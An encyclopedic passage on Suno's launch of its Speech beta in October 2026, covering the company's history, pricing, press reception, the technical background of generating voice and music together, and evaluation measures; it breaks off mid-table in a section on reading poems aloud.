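# Suno's October 2026 move from AI music into spoken-word "creative entertainment"

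## Suno and its products before Speech

Suno is an American company that makes AI music software. A user types a description of a song, and the app returns a complete recording with instruments, lyrics and a singing voice. On 1 October 2026 the company opened a public beta of Speech, a tool that turns text into a spoken voice with original background music in one track. A public beta is an unfinished product opened to all users to reveal its faults and uses. In *Introducing Speech (beta)*, Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody (2026), linked the tool to "creative entertainment", the company's term for songs, stories or art that people make with AI because they enjoy making them. He also wrote that music would always be at the heart of Suno. Some of the company's earlier work already involved talking voices.

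### Origins

Four people founded Suno in 2022. Kyle Tianshi (2026), in *Suno*, a company profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, lists them as Mikey Shulman, the chief executive; Georg Kucsko, the chief technology officer; Martin Camacho, the president; and Keenan Freyberg, the chief operating officer until January 2025. All four played music as a hobby. They met at Kensho, which applied AI to financial data and which S&P Global bought in 2018. Shulman ran machine learning there and Kucsko ran AI research; both hold physics doctorates from Harvard. Suno is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and takes its name from a Hindi word for "listen". It had ten staff when it launched its app in December 2023 and, according to Tianshi, 461 in August 2026.

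Suno's founders started with software to analyse audio rather than generate songs. In *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Shulman recalled that they had roughly calculated that generating good music would take computing power and model sizes a couple of orders of magnitude out of reach. They then found a way to compress sound far more efficiently than they had expected, which made generation feasible.

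Suno released Bark, an open-source model that turns text into speech and other sounds, on 20 April 2023. It was one of the company's first releases and came before its song app. In the sample prompt that Suno (2023) published with the code, a speaker gives a name, hesitates with an "uh", says they like pizza and laughs. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that many people advised against building a music company and that speech had plenty of obvious business uses. The founders chose music anyway, largely because they kept staying up late to play with it. Their early clips lasted 12.5 seconds and did not always contain the words they had asked for. In mid-2023 they put a song-making bot on the chat platform Discord to see whether strangers would enjoy it too, and a great many did.

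Two choices from this period shaped Suno's later work. Suno made songs with lyrics, although background music would have been easier, and it made whole songs, while rivals offered short clips with cleaner sound. Shulman explained both choices by saying that a song tells a story, and he added in hindsight that people respond to a human voice in a way they do not respond to instruments alone. He admitted that the audio was poor as a result, and that for a long time anyone could recognise a Suno track within a second by how bad it sounded.

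### From a typed description to a song

Suno's products use a generative audio model, a neural network that produces new sound from a text or audio prompt. A neural network is a program that engineers train by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its output resembles a set of examples, instead of writing each rule themselves. For an audio model, the examples are digital recordings, which are long lists of measurements of a sound wave (48,000 per second in Suno's case). Training fits the model to the patterns in these lists and to the words that describe them. The model can then produce a new list from a new description, and a loudspeaker turns that list into sound.

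A prompt is whatever the user supplies to steer the result. *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WBUR, describes a reporter's visit to Suno in January 2026. Shulman and a research scientist typed a few words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute), got a rhythm track back, and refined it with editing tools. Prompts can also be vaguer. For Axios' *Gen AI music app Suno comes out of stealth*, a reporter asked for a funky song about the craziness of AI hype and received two different 80-second songs, each with its own title and lyrics.

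Shulman has described how Suno turns a request into a song, using the example of an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes lyrics from the "road trip" part. The software then expands "1990s hip-hop" into a fuller set of style cues, and the audio model produces the sound from the lyrics and cues together. Users can also write the lyrics themselves. Suno's terminology reflects this split. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, a 2025 study that covered 81,434 Suno songs from 2024, found that "prompt" in Suno's own data meant the text in the lyrics box, while the user's general description was stored in a separate field. In everyday use, "prompt" covers the description, the lyrics and any recording the user uploads.

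Text-to-speech is an older and narrower kind of software. It reads text aloud in a synthetic voice, normally without music, as a navigation app or a screen reader does. The user provides the words, and the software supplies pronunciation, pauses and emphasis.

Singing a sentence is a different task from speaking it. When someone says "The rain has stopped," their pitch slides up and down continuously and usually falls at the end. The length of each syllable depends on emphasis, and the speaker can pause anywhere. A singer puts each syllable on a note of a melody, holds it for a set number of beats, and starts each line in time with the accompaniment. A model that generates singing must therefore fit the words to a melody and a beat. To generate speech, it must get the emphasis and pauses right without a melody to follow, and listeners notice mistakes quickly because they hear ordinary talk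 all day.

### Products from December 2023 to September 2026

Suno opened its web app to the public in December 2023, the same week Microsoft built Suno into its AI assistant, Copilot. Shulman had expected to stay on Discord for a while, but 90 percent of the traffic moved to the web within five days. The company's index of its posts, which accompanies Shulman's *Suno raises $400M+ Series D at a $5.4B Valuation* (2026), dates the v3 model to 21 March 2024. Tianshi dates v3 to April and wrongly calls it Suno's first music model; the app was already making songs in December. Users could make two-minute songs with v3, and by v4.5, in May 2025, tracks could run to eight minutes.

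In 2025 Suno also began building products for people who already knew how to make music. It bought WavTool, a browser-based music editor, in June and introduced Suno Studio on 25 September. Studio is a digital audio workstation, a program for recording, arranging and mixing music, with AI generation added. Users can split a song into separate vocal and instrument layers, edit them on a timeline and have the model write a new part. Suno released Studio 2.0 on 13 August 2026. According to Sina's *AI编曲控制台Suno Studio 2.0发布* (2026), its most important addition was support for MIDI, a standard format that stores notes as instructions instead of recorded sound, and this brought Studio closer to a conventional workstation.

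Other releases were for more personal uses. On 26 March 2026 Suno released v5.5 with Voices, a feature that lets users generate songs in their own voice after recording or uploading a sample. Suno promised in *Introducing v5.5* (2026) that this needed no studio or microphone setup. The release also let users train a personal version of the model on at least six of their own tracks. Voices was for singing, but it got customers used to the idea that a Suno track could use a specific person's voice.

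On 15 July, Suno added song generation to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. Marcus Mendes (2026), in *Suno now lets iPhone users generate songs directly in iMessage*, explained that anyone with the Suno app could make a song from a text prompt or a voice memo without leaving the conversation. He put the company's paying subscribers at more than two million. Kris Holt (2026), in *Suno brings its gen AI music gunk to iMessage*, suggested singing a silly song in a voice note instead. Of the products before Speech, this is probably the closest to it in purpose, since it produces a small piece of audio for one friend or group chat. Brody's post similarly describes much of Suno's ordinary use as making songs for birthdays, weddings, worship, children and inside jokes.

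Suno's last big release before Speech was v6, a set of three models, on 9 September 2026. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that these were the first models Suno had developed under its partnerships with music companies, including Warner Music Group, which had earlier sued Suno. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) described v6 as precise and predictable, v6-wild as giving more varied and unexpected results, and v6-mini as a faster version for everybody. Users could now change a single lyric or section of a song by asking in plain language, and could start from an image or a video as well as from text and audio. Suno said it would retire all its older models as v6 rolled out.

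### Free and paid plans

Suno offers a free plan and paid subscriptions. Each song uses credits, and the plans differ mainly in how many credits and which tools they include.

| Plan | Price per month | Songs | Music models | Studio | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10 a day | v6-mini | No | No |
| Pro | $10 | up to 500 a month | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | No | Yes |
| Premier | $30 | up to 2,000 a month | v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | Yes | Yes |

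Tianshi's profile of August 2026 lists the same prices and song limits that Axios reported at the launch in December 2023, but what users could do with their songs changed in the meantime. A joint press release from November 2025, published by Barchart as *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*, announced that once the new licensed models arrived, free users would be able to play and share their songs but not download them, and paying users would have a monthly download cap. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reported that the cap for subscribers was in place by the time v6 launched.

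Suno reserved Voices, its voice clone tool, for Pro and Premier subscribers in March, then brought it to phones in August and gave free users a limited version, Music Business Worldwide reported in *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android*.

### Spoken passages before Speech

People were getting Suno to talk well before October 2026. In *Make Suno AI Speak Not Sing*, a guide to the v5 model, Gary Whittaker (2026) warned that narration without singing would not work every time because Suno was built for music. He recommended combining a restrictive style description with text laid out as spoken word. His warning is easier to believe because he promotes a paid course alongside the guide and so has some reason to make the method look good.

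A second guide on his site, Jack Righteous' *When the World Was a Whisper*, describes one attempt in detail. The aim was a bedtime story about the creation of the world, in a child's speaking voice over quiet music. Marking the text with "Verse" and "Chorus" produced a pop song. Calling the piece a "lullaby ballad" or asking for gentle "sung narration" brought melody back into the voice. The prompt that worked specified spoken narration with soft harp and lullaby piano, and ruled out any chorus or song structure.

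This is one user's trial, with no count of how often each wording failed, and the guide's reasons for the failures are guesses. Suno's *Lyrics improvements on Web* (2026), a release note from July, supports the point about labels. It tells users to add labels such as "Verse" and "Outro" to show how a song should flow, which would help explain why a story with those labels came out as a song. The rest fits Shulman's account of the system, in which the audio model receives only lyrics and style cues. Tianshi's description of the app's advanced controls includes a setting for the gender of the singing voice and sliders for weirdness and style, but nothing that would switch from singing to speech. Users who wanted speech had to ask for it in words, with no guarantee of getting it.

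Some writers wanted their words sung. The poet Telisha Jones used Suno to turn her poems into songs under the name Xania Monet, reached several Billboard charts in September 2025 and signed a record deal worth $3 million. Someone who wanted a poem read aloud over music had to use a workaround like Whittaker's or record the voice in one program and add the music in another.

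## The launch: a month of small-group testing, then a public beta

Suno gave these users a direct method on Thursday 1 October 2026, when Brody announced Speech in a post and opened the beta to everyone. The user types an idea, a poem or some other text and describes a voice and a musical style. Suno built the tool into its existing service instead of launching a separate app. It works on mobile and web, according to *What's New*, Suno's running list of releases.

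It is unclear whether Speech accepts recordings, and so whether someone could use it to set a grandparent's real voice to music. Brody mentioned only typed text in his instructions, but he also wrote that Suno's staff had given ordinary voice notes an epic score while developing the tool. They may have fed the recordings into Speech, or typed out the words and had a synthetic voice read them.

### The claim to be first

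Brody called Speech "the first audio model that generates voice and music together as one cohesive track". He presumably meant a speaking voice, since the models behind Suno's songs had combined a voice with music since 2023. In its release list, Suno made the narrower claim that Speech was the first model to create a speech and its soundtrack together. Whether either claim is true depends on how other companies' earlier models worked, but neither came with a comparison to those models or a technical description of Speech.

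### Brody's post and Shulman's remark

Two executives separately discussed the wider purpose of Speech. Brody opened his post by defining creative entertainment and predicting that it would shape the next wave of consumer technology. He then assured readers that music would stay at the heart of Suno, and said the company's vision had always extended to other forms of expression.

Shulman's remark that Suno wants to be a destination for creative entertainment appears in a Telugu-language story that the Indian news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) published about seven hours after Brody's post, which does not include the remark. According to Andhrajyothy, Shulman also said that people could write a poem themselves and make it more attractive with background music, and he expressed confidence that the music business would embrace AI.

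The story names no source for these remarks. They probably come from Bloomberg, because Digimuziek's *Suno Speech* (2026), a post on a Dutch blog about streaming and AI music, lists a Bloomberg report of 1 October among its sources. This is an inference, since the Dutch post does not include the remark. Shulman's exact English words are also uncertain. The Telugu text spells out the English phrase "creator entertainment", which is probably a slip for Suno's own term, "creative entertainment".

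### The month of testing

Brody wrote that Suno had spent the past month testing Speech with "a small group of users", so the test began around the start of September. Suno released v6 on 9 September, which means v6 was public for about three weeks of the test. Testers already had a working version of Speech at or soon after the v6 launch, so Suno did not build Speech in response to the public reception of v6.

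Suno's v6 release note does not mention a speech tool. One of its sample prompts is for a song based on an image, a recording and a journal entry. Three weeks later, a user could have had Suno read the journal entry aloud instead of turning it into a song.

The overlap makes feedback from that month harder to interpret. The blog Digimuziek reported, without giving figures, that many users disliked the quality of v6 and preferred the older models. A tester who complained about the music behind a reading might have been unhappy with Speech or with the sound of Suno's new models in general. Suno has not said whether Speech shares any technology with v6.

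Suno published very little about the test. It did not say how many people took part, how it chose them, which languages they used, how many tracks they made or what it measured, and it released no results. The announcement quoted no tester, and its examples seem to come from the company's own staff. Brody wrote about what "we" made during development, including bedtime stories for "our kids".

A small test can still be useful, because common faults show up quickly. If one track in ten has a noticeable fault, a tester who makes 20 tracks has an 88 percent chance of hearing it at least once, and a few dozen testers would almost certainly find it. Testers can also show a company where the instructions confuse people and what they make when nobody tells them what the tool is for. Brody described similar aims for the public beta, saying Suno wanted to learn what people love, what does not work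 yet and what they want to do next.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. If 100 testers make ten tracks each and none of the 1,000 tracks has a particular fault, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. If each of Suno's roughly two million paying subscribers made one track, up to 6,000 tracks could have the fault. The uncertainty would be larger still because the rule assumes independent trials, and tracks by the same person tend to resemble one another.

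People who agree to try an unfinished Suno product probably like Suno already, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to what other people will think. They are also unlikely to spend much time trying to misuse the tool. A month is too short to tell whether people will keep making spoken tracks after the novelty wears off.

The test also cannot show that Speech sounds better than the older method of recording a voice, choosing music and mixing the two, unless Suno compared them. A fair comparison would use the same texts for both methods and ask listeners to rate the results without knowing which was which. Suno has not reported such a comparison.

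### The faults that Suno admitted

Brody joked about two faults. British accents occasionally slip into Australian ones and back, and dramatic pauses can be too dramatic. He gave no figures for how often either happens.

The pauses are a predictable weak point for a company whose models were first trained to generate songs, since speech has no beat to set the length of a silence. Some listeners will enjoy an overlong pause in a mock-serious reading of a friend's text messages, but it would be a bigger problem in a guided meditation, where people may be breathing in time with the voice.

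When the accent wanders, the model fails to keep the same speaker throughout a track, since even small changes in the vowels are enough to suggest a different speaker. The voice may slip between British and Australian accents because the two are similar (speakers of both usually drop the "r" in "car"), but Suno has not explained the cause. The fault probably matters more in a long story than in a ten-second birthday greeting because the voice has more time to drift.

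### A trial in Dutch

Few outside trials appeared in the first days. The blog Digimuziek published one on 6 October. Its author, who signs as Hans, gave Speech a Dutch text, called the result a disaster and linked to the track.

A note at the bottom of the same article contradicts this. The note's writer had not been able to try Speech, had relied on Bloomberg and the AI news site Unite.ai, and suggested that a test with a Dutch example would make the piece stronger. The note ends with an offer to write a search-friendly title, and it looks like a chatbot's message to whoever had asked for a draft, left in by mistake. Hans most likely ran the suggested test and added the result without deleting the note. The link to a track on Suno's own site supports this.

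Even so, Hans reported only one attempt with one text and did not describe what went wrong. His report is a reason to doubt that Speech was ready for Dutch in its first week, but it is not evidence about English, which Suno used for its own examples. Brody had neither promised that Speech would work in Dutch nor warned that it might fail in other languages.

### Press reception

Much of the early coverage repeated Suno's announcement, and some of it changed the meaning. Europa Press' *Suno incorpora la generación de voz a su plataforma de música* (2026) said that users could choose the voice, style and accent. Suno had promised only that users could describe the voice, and accents were one of the two things it had admitted getting wrong. Europa Press also translated the product's name, Speech, when quoting Brody, so a sentence about the product as a new way to turn an idea into something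 personal became a general statement about language.

In France, Gouin-Peyrot (2026) headlined *Le générateur de musique par IA Suno ne s'arrête plus au son* with the claim that Suno could now sing, which it had done from the start. His summary was more accurate, and in it he described the company's own verdict on quality as mixed. Andhrajyothy presented Speech as a feature that adds music to a user's words, but omitted that it also generates the voice.

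In *业界首个：AI音乐制作平台Suno推出Speech语音生成功能* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) called Speech the first "end-to-end" closed-source model to produce a reading and original music in a single pass. "End-to-end" means that one system does the whole job, from text to finished sound, and "closed-source" means that the company keeps the model's code private. Neither term is in Brody's post, and IT之家 did not say where they came from. "Closed-source" also weakens the claim, because an open model could have done the same thing earlier.

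### Price, access and later changes

Free users got access to Speech on the first day of the public beta, whereas they had waited months for Voices. The cost of a spoken track is less clear. Suno usually states in its release list which plans include a new feature, and for one later release it adds that songs use the customer's credits, but the Speech entry includes neither detail.

Suno also gave no maximum length or list of supported languages, either there or in Brody's post. On 9 October, Blanco (2026) added Speech to the list of new features in *Suno AI*, a guide for the hosting company Donweb. In the same update, he removed prices and credit amounts for Suno's plans because he could not confirm them in the official sources he checked.

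By 23 November, Suno had added seven more releases to its list, and none of them changed Speech:

- albums, which let users publish a collection of tracks together
- two sets of improvements to Studio
- shared workspaces and shared custom models for people who work together
- an iPhone update with support for a new folding model and for AirPlay speakers
- a beta that lets people make songs from inside chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT
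- a daily song challenge

Most of these are for making, organising or playing songs. Suno described the chatbot connection only as a way to create and remix songs, although it would have been an obvious place to offer spoken tracks, since people already write stories and poems with chatbots.

The Studio updates may help people who work with speech, although Suno did not present them that way. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), released on 8 October, made clips without a regular rhythm, such as unaccompanied vocals, easier to line up on the timeline. A later update lets Studio automatically stretch imported audio to match a project's tempo, but leaves clips without a steady beat at their original speed. Suno has not said whether Studio can split a Speech track into separate voice and music layers, as it can with a song.

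In those first eight weeks, Suno's release list included no announcement of a fix for the accents or pauses, no end date for the beta, and no figures for how many people had tried Speech or how many tracks they had made. Suno runs its models on its own servers and can adjust them without telling anyone, so the accents and pauses may have improved since October.

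## How one model can make voice and music together

Suno has not published a technical description of Speech, so outsiders can only infer how it works from Suno's wording, its older models and similar systems. Users start with either a prompt or their own script, according to Blake Crosley's *Suno Guide* (2026), an independent manual.

When the user supplies only an idea, Suno first has to generate the words. It uses a large language model to do this for songs, and probably does the same for spoken word. A request for a pep talk before a driving test would become a short script, while a finished poem could go through unchanged.

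There are two basic ways to turn the script into a track. A pipeline produces the voice and the music separately and then mixes them, while joint generation produces both together in one model, so that each can shape the other. Suno's wording suggests joint generation, especially "in one take" in its release list. So does IT之家's description of Speech as "end-to-end", though IT之家 gives no source for it.

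### Making the voice and the music separately

In a pipeline, a text-to-speech program turns the script into a recording of the voice alone. A music model makes an instrumental piece of about the same length, which producers call a bed. A mixer then turns the music down and combines the two recordings. Many mixers lower the music only while someone speaks and bring it back up in the gaps, which is called ducking.

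*MM-StoryAgent* (2025), a system for making narrated storybook videos, uses separate models for voice, music and sound effects. It sends the story to CosyVoice, a text-to-speech model. For the music, it writes a description based on the story's setting and content, revises it, and passes it to MusicGen, a music model from Meta. It can also fetch existing music from an online library, because generated music sometimes comes out badly.

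The music model in this system receives a summary of the story but not the narrator's recording. It therefore has no information about when the narrator pauses or how many seconds pass before the wolf appears. A musical phrase matches a sentence only by chance, unless someone adjusts the timing afterwards.

The advantage of a pipeline is that the parts stay separate, so a user can correct a mispronounced name, replace the piano with strings or make the music quieter without changing anything else. The voice can also come from a program built only to read text accurately.

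### Making them together

A joint model produces a single sound wave that contains both the voice and the music, just as a microphone in a café records a speaker and a piano as one series of measurements. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno's music models don't distinguish between vocals and instruments and treat everything as sound. He thought building in musical knowledge would limit them. If engineers restricted a model to the 12 notes of Western music, for example, it could never produce the pitches between them.

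If Speech follows the same approach, Suno could have replaced singing with talking by training a similar model on different examples. Suno has not disclosed what it used.

Generating the voice and music together could make them fit better. A musical phrase could end with a sentence, a pause could fall where a chord resolves, and the music could grow louder as a story reaches its climax. The model would still have to learn these patterns from examples. *Story2MIDI* (2025) described making music that follows a story's changing emotions as a little-explored problem, partly because few large datasets pair stories with suitable music. The researchers began with the easier task of matching music to a text's overall mood.

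Training on speech and music together may also improve the speech. In *UniSonate*, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on speech, music and sound effects, and found that its speech had more expressive rhythm and intonation than speech from single-task models. *InstructAudio* (2025) cites an earlier system, Vevo2, in which training on speech improved the singing and training on singing made the speech more expressive. This is encouraging for Suno, which has spent years on singing, although a pipeline could also use a voice model trained this way.

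A joint track has no separate volume control for the music. To correct one word, the user may have to generate that passage again and accept different music behind it. Suno's tool for splitting songs into layers might help, if it works on Speech tracks. According to Blake Crosley, the tool is for paying subscribers, and each chosen part costs 10 credits to extract. Such tools have to estimate which sounds belong to the voice, so traces of music can remain.

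A model that generates sound from text can also skip, repeat or change words, and a wrong word matters more in a wedding speech than in a chorus.

### How sound becomes audio tokens

Sound recorded at 48,000 measurements a second contains 2.88 million measurements a minute, or twice that in stereo. A model that predicted them one at a time would have to keep track of millions of steps to stay consistent with the start of a story. Engineers therefore convert the sound into audio tokens. Each token is a number, taken from a fixed list, that stands for a short slice of sound, and a model can predict tokens the way a language model predicts words.

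EnCodec, a compression program from Meta, is a well-documented example. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes how it divides audio with 24,000 samples a second into 75 frames, each covering 320 samples, or about 13 thousandths of a second. A neural network summarises each frame as a set of numbers. EnCodec then finds the closest match in a codebook, a table of 1,024 learned patterns, and keeps only the match's position in the table, which is the token.

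One match out of 1,024 is only a rough description of a sound, so EnCodec calculates what the first match missed, finds the closest match for that remainder in a second codebook, and repeats the process with further codebooks. This method, called residual vector quantisation, is like giving a length as 7 metres, then 3 decimetres, then 8 centimetres. Eight codebooks contain only 8,192 patterns in total, but a frame can combine them in about a trillion trillion ways. To play the sound, EnCodec adds up the chosen patterns, and a second neural network turns the result back into a sound wave.

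The number of tokens depends on the version of EnCodec, because the one for 48,000 samples a second also uses twice as many frames.

| Audio | Values per minute | Frames per second | Tokens per minute, at 8 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 samples a second, mono | 1.44 million | 75 | 36,000 |
| 48,000 samples a second, stereo | 5.76 million (2.88 million per channel) | 150 | 72,000 |

In the mono version, the model has to predict 40 times fewer items than there are samples. The saving in data is larger still. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) gives the standard formula:

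bits per second = frames per second × tokens per frame × log₂(codebook size)

A choice among 1,024 patterns takes 10 bits, so the mono version needs 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second. Uncompressed sound at the same sampling rate needs 384,000 bits a second at the usual 16 bits per sample.

Newer systems compress audio much further. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft speech model that uses only 7.5 frames a second. The model represents each frame with a set of continuous values instead of numbers from a fixed list, so a single frame can hold more detail. It can process ninety minutes of talk, or 40,500 frames, at once. The same recording would take 3.24 million tokens in EnCodec's mono format. Suno's early breakthrough was also in compression, but the company has not published the format it uses now.

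### How Bark turned text into sound

Bark, the open model that Suno released in 2023, is the best-documented example of Suno's own approach. It uses three neural networks in a row, followed by EnCodec. Suno's description of the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, sets out the stages:

1. The first network reads the text and predicts semantic tokens, a compact plan of the audio.
2. The second turns this plan into coarse audio tokens, which belong to the first two EnCodec codebooks.
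3. The third uses the coarse tokens to predict the full set from all eight codebooks, which adds the fine detail.
4. EnCodec converts the tokens into a sound wave.

In this order, Bark generates the broad outline of the sound before the detail. By default, it worked best with about 13 seconds of speech. At 75 frames a second, that is 975 frames, or 7,800 tokens in total, of which 1,950 are coarse.

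Conventional text-to-speech programs often convert writing into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, before producing audio. Bark skipped this step, which Suno said allowed it to handle song lyrics and sound effects as well as ordinary speech. Users could request music, a laugh or a sigh by adding a tag to the text. In principle, Bark made no distinction between speech and music, and it sometimes sang text that had no musical markings. Putting musical note symbols around the words made singing more likely.

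This flexibility made Bark unpredictable. Suno warned that it could depart from the script and produce anything from perfect speech to several people arguing at a baseball game, recorded with bad microphones. Speech may have a completely different design, since Suno has had more than three years to replace Bark's methods. But Bark shows that Suno was already working with speech and music in one system before it launched its song app.

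### Why accents may drift and pauses may stretch

Brody admitted that accents wander and pauses run too long. Suno has not explained either fault, but both would be natural in a model that produces sound piece by piece. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno chose this approach, called autoregression, for its songs. An autoregressive model predicts the next piece of sound from the pieces before it, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The main alternative, diffusion, starts with random noise and gradually refines a whole clip.

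Suppose a user asks for a warm British voice. An autoregressive model bases each new piece of sound on both that description and the sound it has already made. It usually chooses among several likely continuations with some randomness, so it can produce an Australian-sounding vowel. The model then continues from audio that includes that vowel, which makes another one more likely. The description and the earlier British vowels still favor a British accent, which could explain why it comes back.

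Bark offers some evidence that earlier audio can have this effect. Suno noted that when users gave it a German voice sample and an English text, it usually produced English with a German accent. The accent carried over from the sample without users asking for it.

*Ming-Flash-Omni* (2025), a paper from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, describes a related problem, in which errors build up as a model predicts long sequences of sound. The researchers reduced the rate to 12.5 frames a second partly to limit this. Even a tiny risk at each moment adds up over a long recording. A voice with a one-in-1,000 chance of slipping each second would have a 1 percent chance of slipping during a ten-second greeting, but a 26 percent chance during a five-minute story.

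Pauses can also go wrong through repetition. At 75 frames a second, a two-second silence is 150 quiet frames in a row. If the voice has a one-in-75 chance of starting again at each frame, the average pause is one second. If the model puts the chance at one in 225 instead, the average pause is three seconds, although the two probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. Real models use far more context, but the example shows how a small error in the probability can make a pause much too long.

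Music may add to the problem. Singers often stay silent for several bars while the band plays, so a model trained on songs could leave similarly long gaps between spoken sentences. Speech may also exaggerate its pauses when a user asks for a dramatic reading.

### Whether Speech was the first

Brody's claim that Speech was the first audio model to generate voice and music together is wrong as worded, even if "voice" means only a speaking voice. An Ant Group model already did this. The March 2026 version of *Ming-Flash-Omni* describes generating speech, sound effects and music together in a single channel, so they come out already mixed. GMT8 Press (2026) dates the open release of the model's version 2.0 to 11 February, nearly eight months before Speech.

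Inclusion AI, Ant Group's research group, advertised the related Ming-omni-tts as the industry's first autoregressive model to generate speech, ambient sound and music together in one channel.

*Dasheng AudioGen*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the electronics company Xiaomi, presented another model, built specifically for clips that combine speech, music and sound effects. The researchers also cited an earlier model, BagPiper, which could generate mixed audio but needed a description of about 500 words for a ten-second clip. BagPiper's developers had not released it openly, so it casts doubt even on IT之家's narrower version of the claim, that Speech was the first closed-source model of its kind. It is unclear, however, whether BagPiper's mixes included a reading over music.

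Suno's older Bark model could produce both speech and music, but Suno's instructions gave no way to describe a soundtrack for a reading. Some users had already got Suno's song models to produce narration over music, although Whittaker warned that half-spoken, half-sung results were common.

Several other models do not contradict Suno's claim, though they may seem to. Peng and colleagues state that VibeVoice generates only speech and cannot handle music. *UniMoE-Audio* (2025) presents one model that can make speech or music, but the researchers tested the two separately. The models in *InstructAudio* and *UniSonate* also handle both speech and music, but this does not show that they can put a reading and its soundtrack in the same clip.

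Speech may still be the first widely available consumer product designed for readings with original music. That would be an achievement, since most people will never install a research model, but Suno made a different claim.

### How well joint generation works

Researchers usually check the words with a measure called word error rate. They run the generated audio through speech-recognition software and compare the transcript with the script:

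word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the script

If the script is "The rain has stopped" and the recognition software transcribes "The train has stopped," one word in four is wrong, so the error rate is 25 percent. Some errors come from the software instead of the voice, especially when music is playing.

The measure doesn't cover whether a reading is pleasant, so researchers also ask people to rate recordings, usually from 1 to 5. Peng and colleagues had 24 listeners judge long conversations from six systems, which took each person about six hours. The larger version of VibeVoice averaged 3.76, ahead of a Google model at 3.66 and one from the voice company ElevenLabs at 3.40. The smaller version had a slightly lower word error rate than the larger one, 1.11 percent compared with 1.29 percent, but listeners gave it only 3.54.

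Those results are for speech without music. *Dasheng AudioGen* tests speech over music, directly comparing joint generation with a pipeline that used Qwen3-TTS, a specialised speech model, for the voice and MusicGen for the music. The researchers also tested the Qwen3-TTS voice on its own.

| Method | Word error rate | Estimated speech quality (higher is better) | Distance from real recordings (lower is better) |
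|---|---|---|---|
| Joint generation | 21.96% | 2.72 | 1.70 |
| Pipeline | 24.31% | 2.26 | 9.55 |
| Speech model alone, without music | 15.60% | 3.49 | 10.20 |

Software produced all three measures. The speech-quality score predicts how people would rate the voice, and the last column compares the overall sound of the generated clips with that of real ones. The speech model scores poorly on that comparison partly because the real clips contain music and its clips do not.

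Joint generation beat the pipeline on all three measures, but it made only slightly fewer word errors, and plain speech was still the easiest to understand. On clips that contained only speech, the joint model had a higher word error rate than the pipeline, at 22.96 percent against 13.14 percent. The clips were different, so the comparison is rough, but adding music seems to have barely raised the joint model's error rate while raising the pipeline's by about 11 percentage points.

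The gap was much wider when the clips also included sound effects. The joint model's error rate was 28.98 percent and the pipeline's was 62.14 percent. The researchers blame masking, where one sound covers another, because each model in the pipeline makes its part without information about how loud the others will be. A sound engineer who balanced the parts by ear could probably avoid much of this masking, so the result is stronger evidence against careless mixing than against pipelines in general.

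The joint model's advantage was clearer in human ratings. Twenty audio professionals rated about 6 percent of the English test clips for overall quality and for how well they matched the description. They scored the joint model significantly higher than the pipeline on both measures in every category that included speech. In those categories, the joint model's overall quality scores did not differ significantly from those of real recordings, although with so few listeners a modest difference could easily go unnoticed. In how well clips matched the description, the joint model differed significantly from real recordings only when the clips combined speech with sound effects.

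The same research suggests that keeping the script separate from the description of the sound helps. The joint model normally received the exact words, the speaker's style and the music in separate fields. When the researchers trained a version with only one general description, the error rate on audiobook passages rose from 10.77 to 52 percent. Brody's instructions for Speech also separate the text from the voice and musical style, but Suno has not said how the model receives them.

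Even the better version made far more errors than Qwen3-TTS, whose error rate on the same passages was 2.15 percent. The researchers attribute this mainly to their model's fixed ten-second length, which cut off longer texts. Because of that limit, the test also cannot show whether a joint model can hold an accent or follow a plot for five minutes.

Suno has published no word error rate or listener ratings for Speech. Users could roughly check a track by running it through transcription software and comparing the transcript with their script. If Speech had the 22 percent error rate of the joint model in the music test, the transcript of a 100-word poem would contain about 22 errors, and the user would have to listen again to tell which were in the reading and which came from the transcription software.

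## Poems, meditations, speeches and children's stories

Brody wrote that Suno's staff used Speech to make poems, meditations, pep talks and bedtime stories while developing it. In its release list, Suno suggested soft piano for a bedtime story and stadium drums for a "hype speech". Each form needs a different kind of voice and music, so Speech could do one well and another badly. Researchers have studied how people respond to synthetic voices in several of these forms, mostly without music, but none of the studies tested Speech.

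### Poems

A short poem is probably the easiest thing to make with Speech. The user supplies the words, and the track can be as short as half a minute, so the voice has little time to drift. Shulman used a poem as his example, according to Andhrajyothy.

Rhythm is the hard part of reading poems aloud. Many English poems have a metre, a regular pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables. A good reader keeps this pattern faintly audible while speaking the sentences naturally. Too much emphasis on the metre makes a poem sound like a nursery rhyme, and too little makes it sound like prose. Readers also have to choose whether to pause at the end of every line or only where the sentence has a natural pause. In free verse, which has no regular metre, the line breaks may be the only guide to the rhythm the poet wanted.

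Song lyrics rarely raise this problem because each line usually gets its own musical phrase. If Suno built Speech from its song models, the voice may also tend to stop at the end of every line of a poem.

Take a four-line example:

> My father owned a broken clock  
> and wound it every night at ten.  
> He said it might remember how  
> to tick. I wind it now and then.

Suppose the user asks for an older woman's voice, low, dry and unhurried, over slow, sparse solo piano with no drums. The poem has 27 words. At 120 words a minute, which is slow for conversation, they take about 13.5 seconds. Pauses might add three seconds, and a few notes before and after the reading another eight, for a track of about 25 seconds. One good version might go like this:

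| Line | Words to stress | Pause | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "broken" | 0.3 seconds at the end | Single notes, no steady beat |
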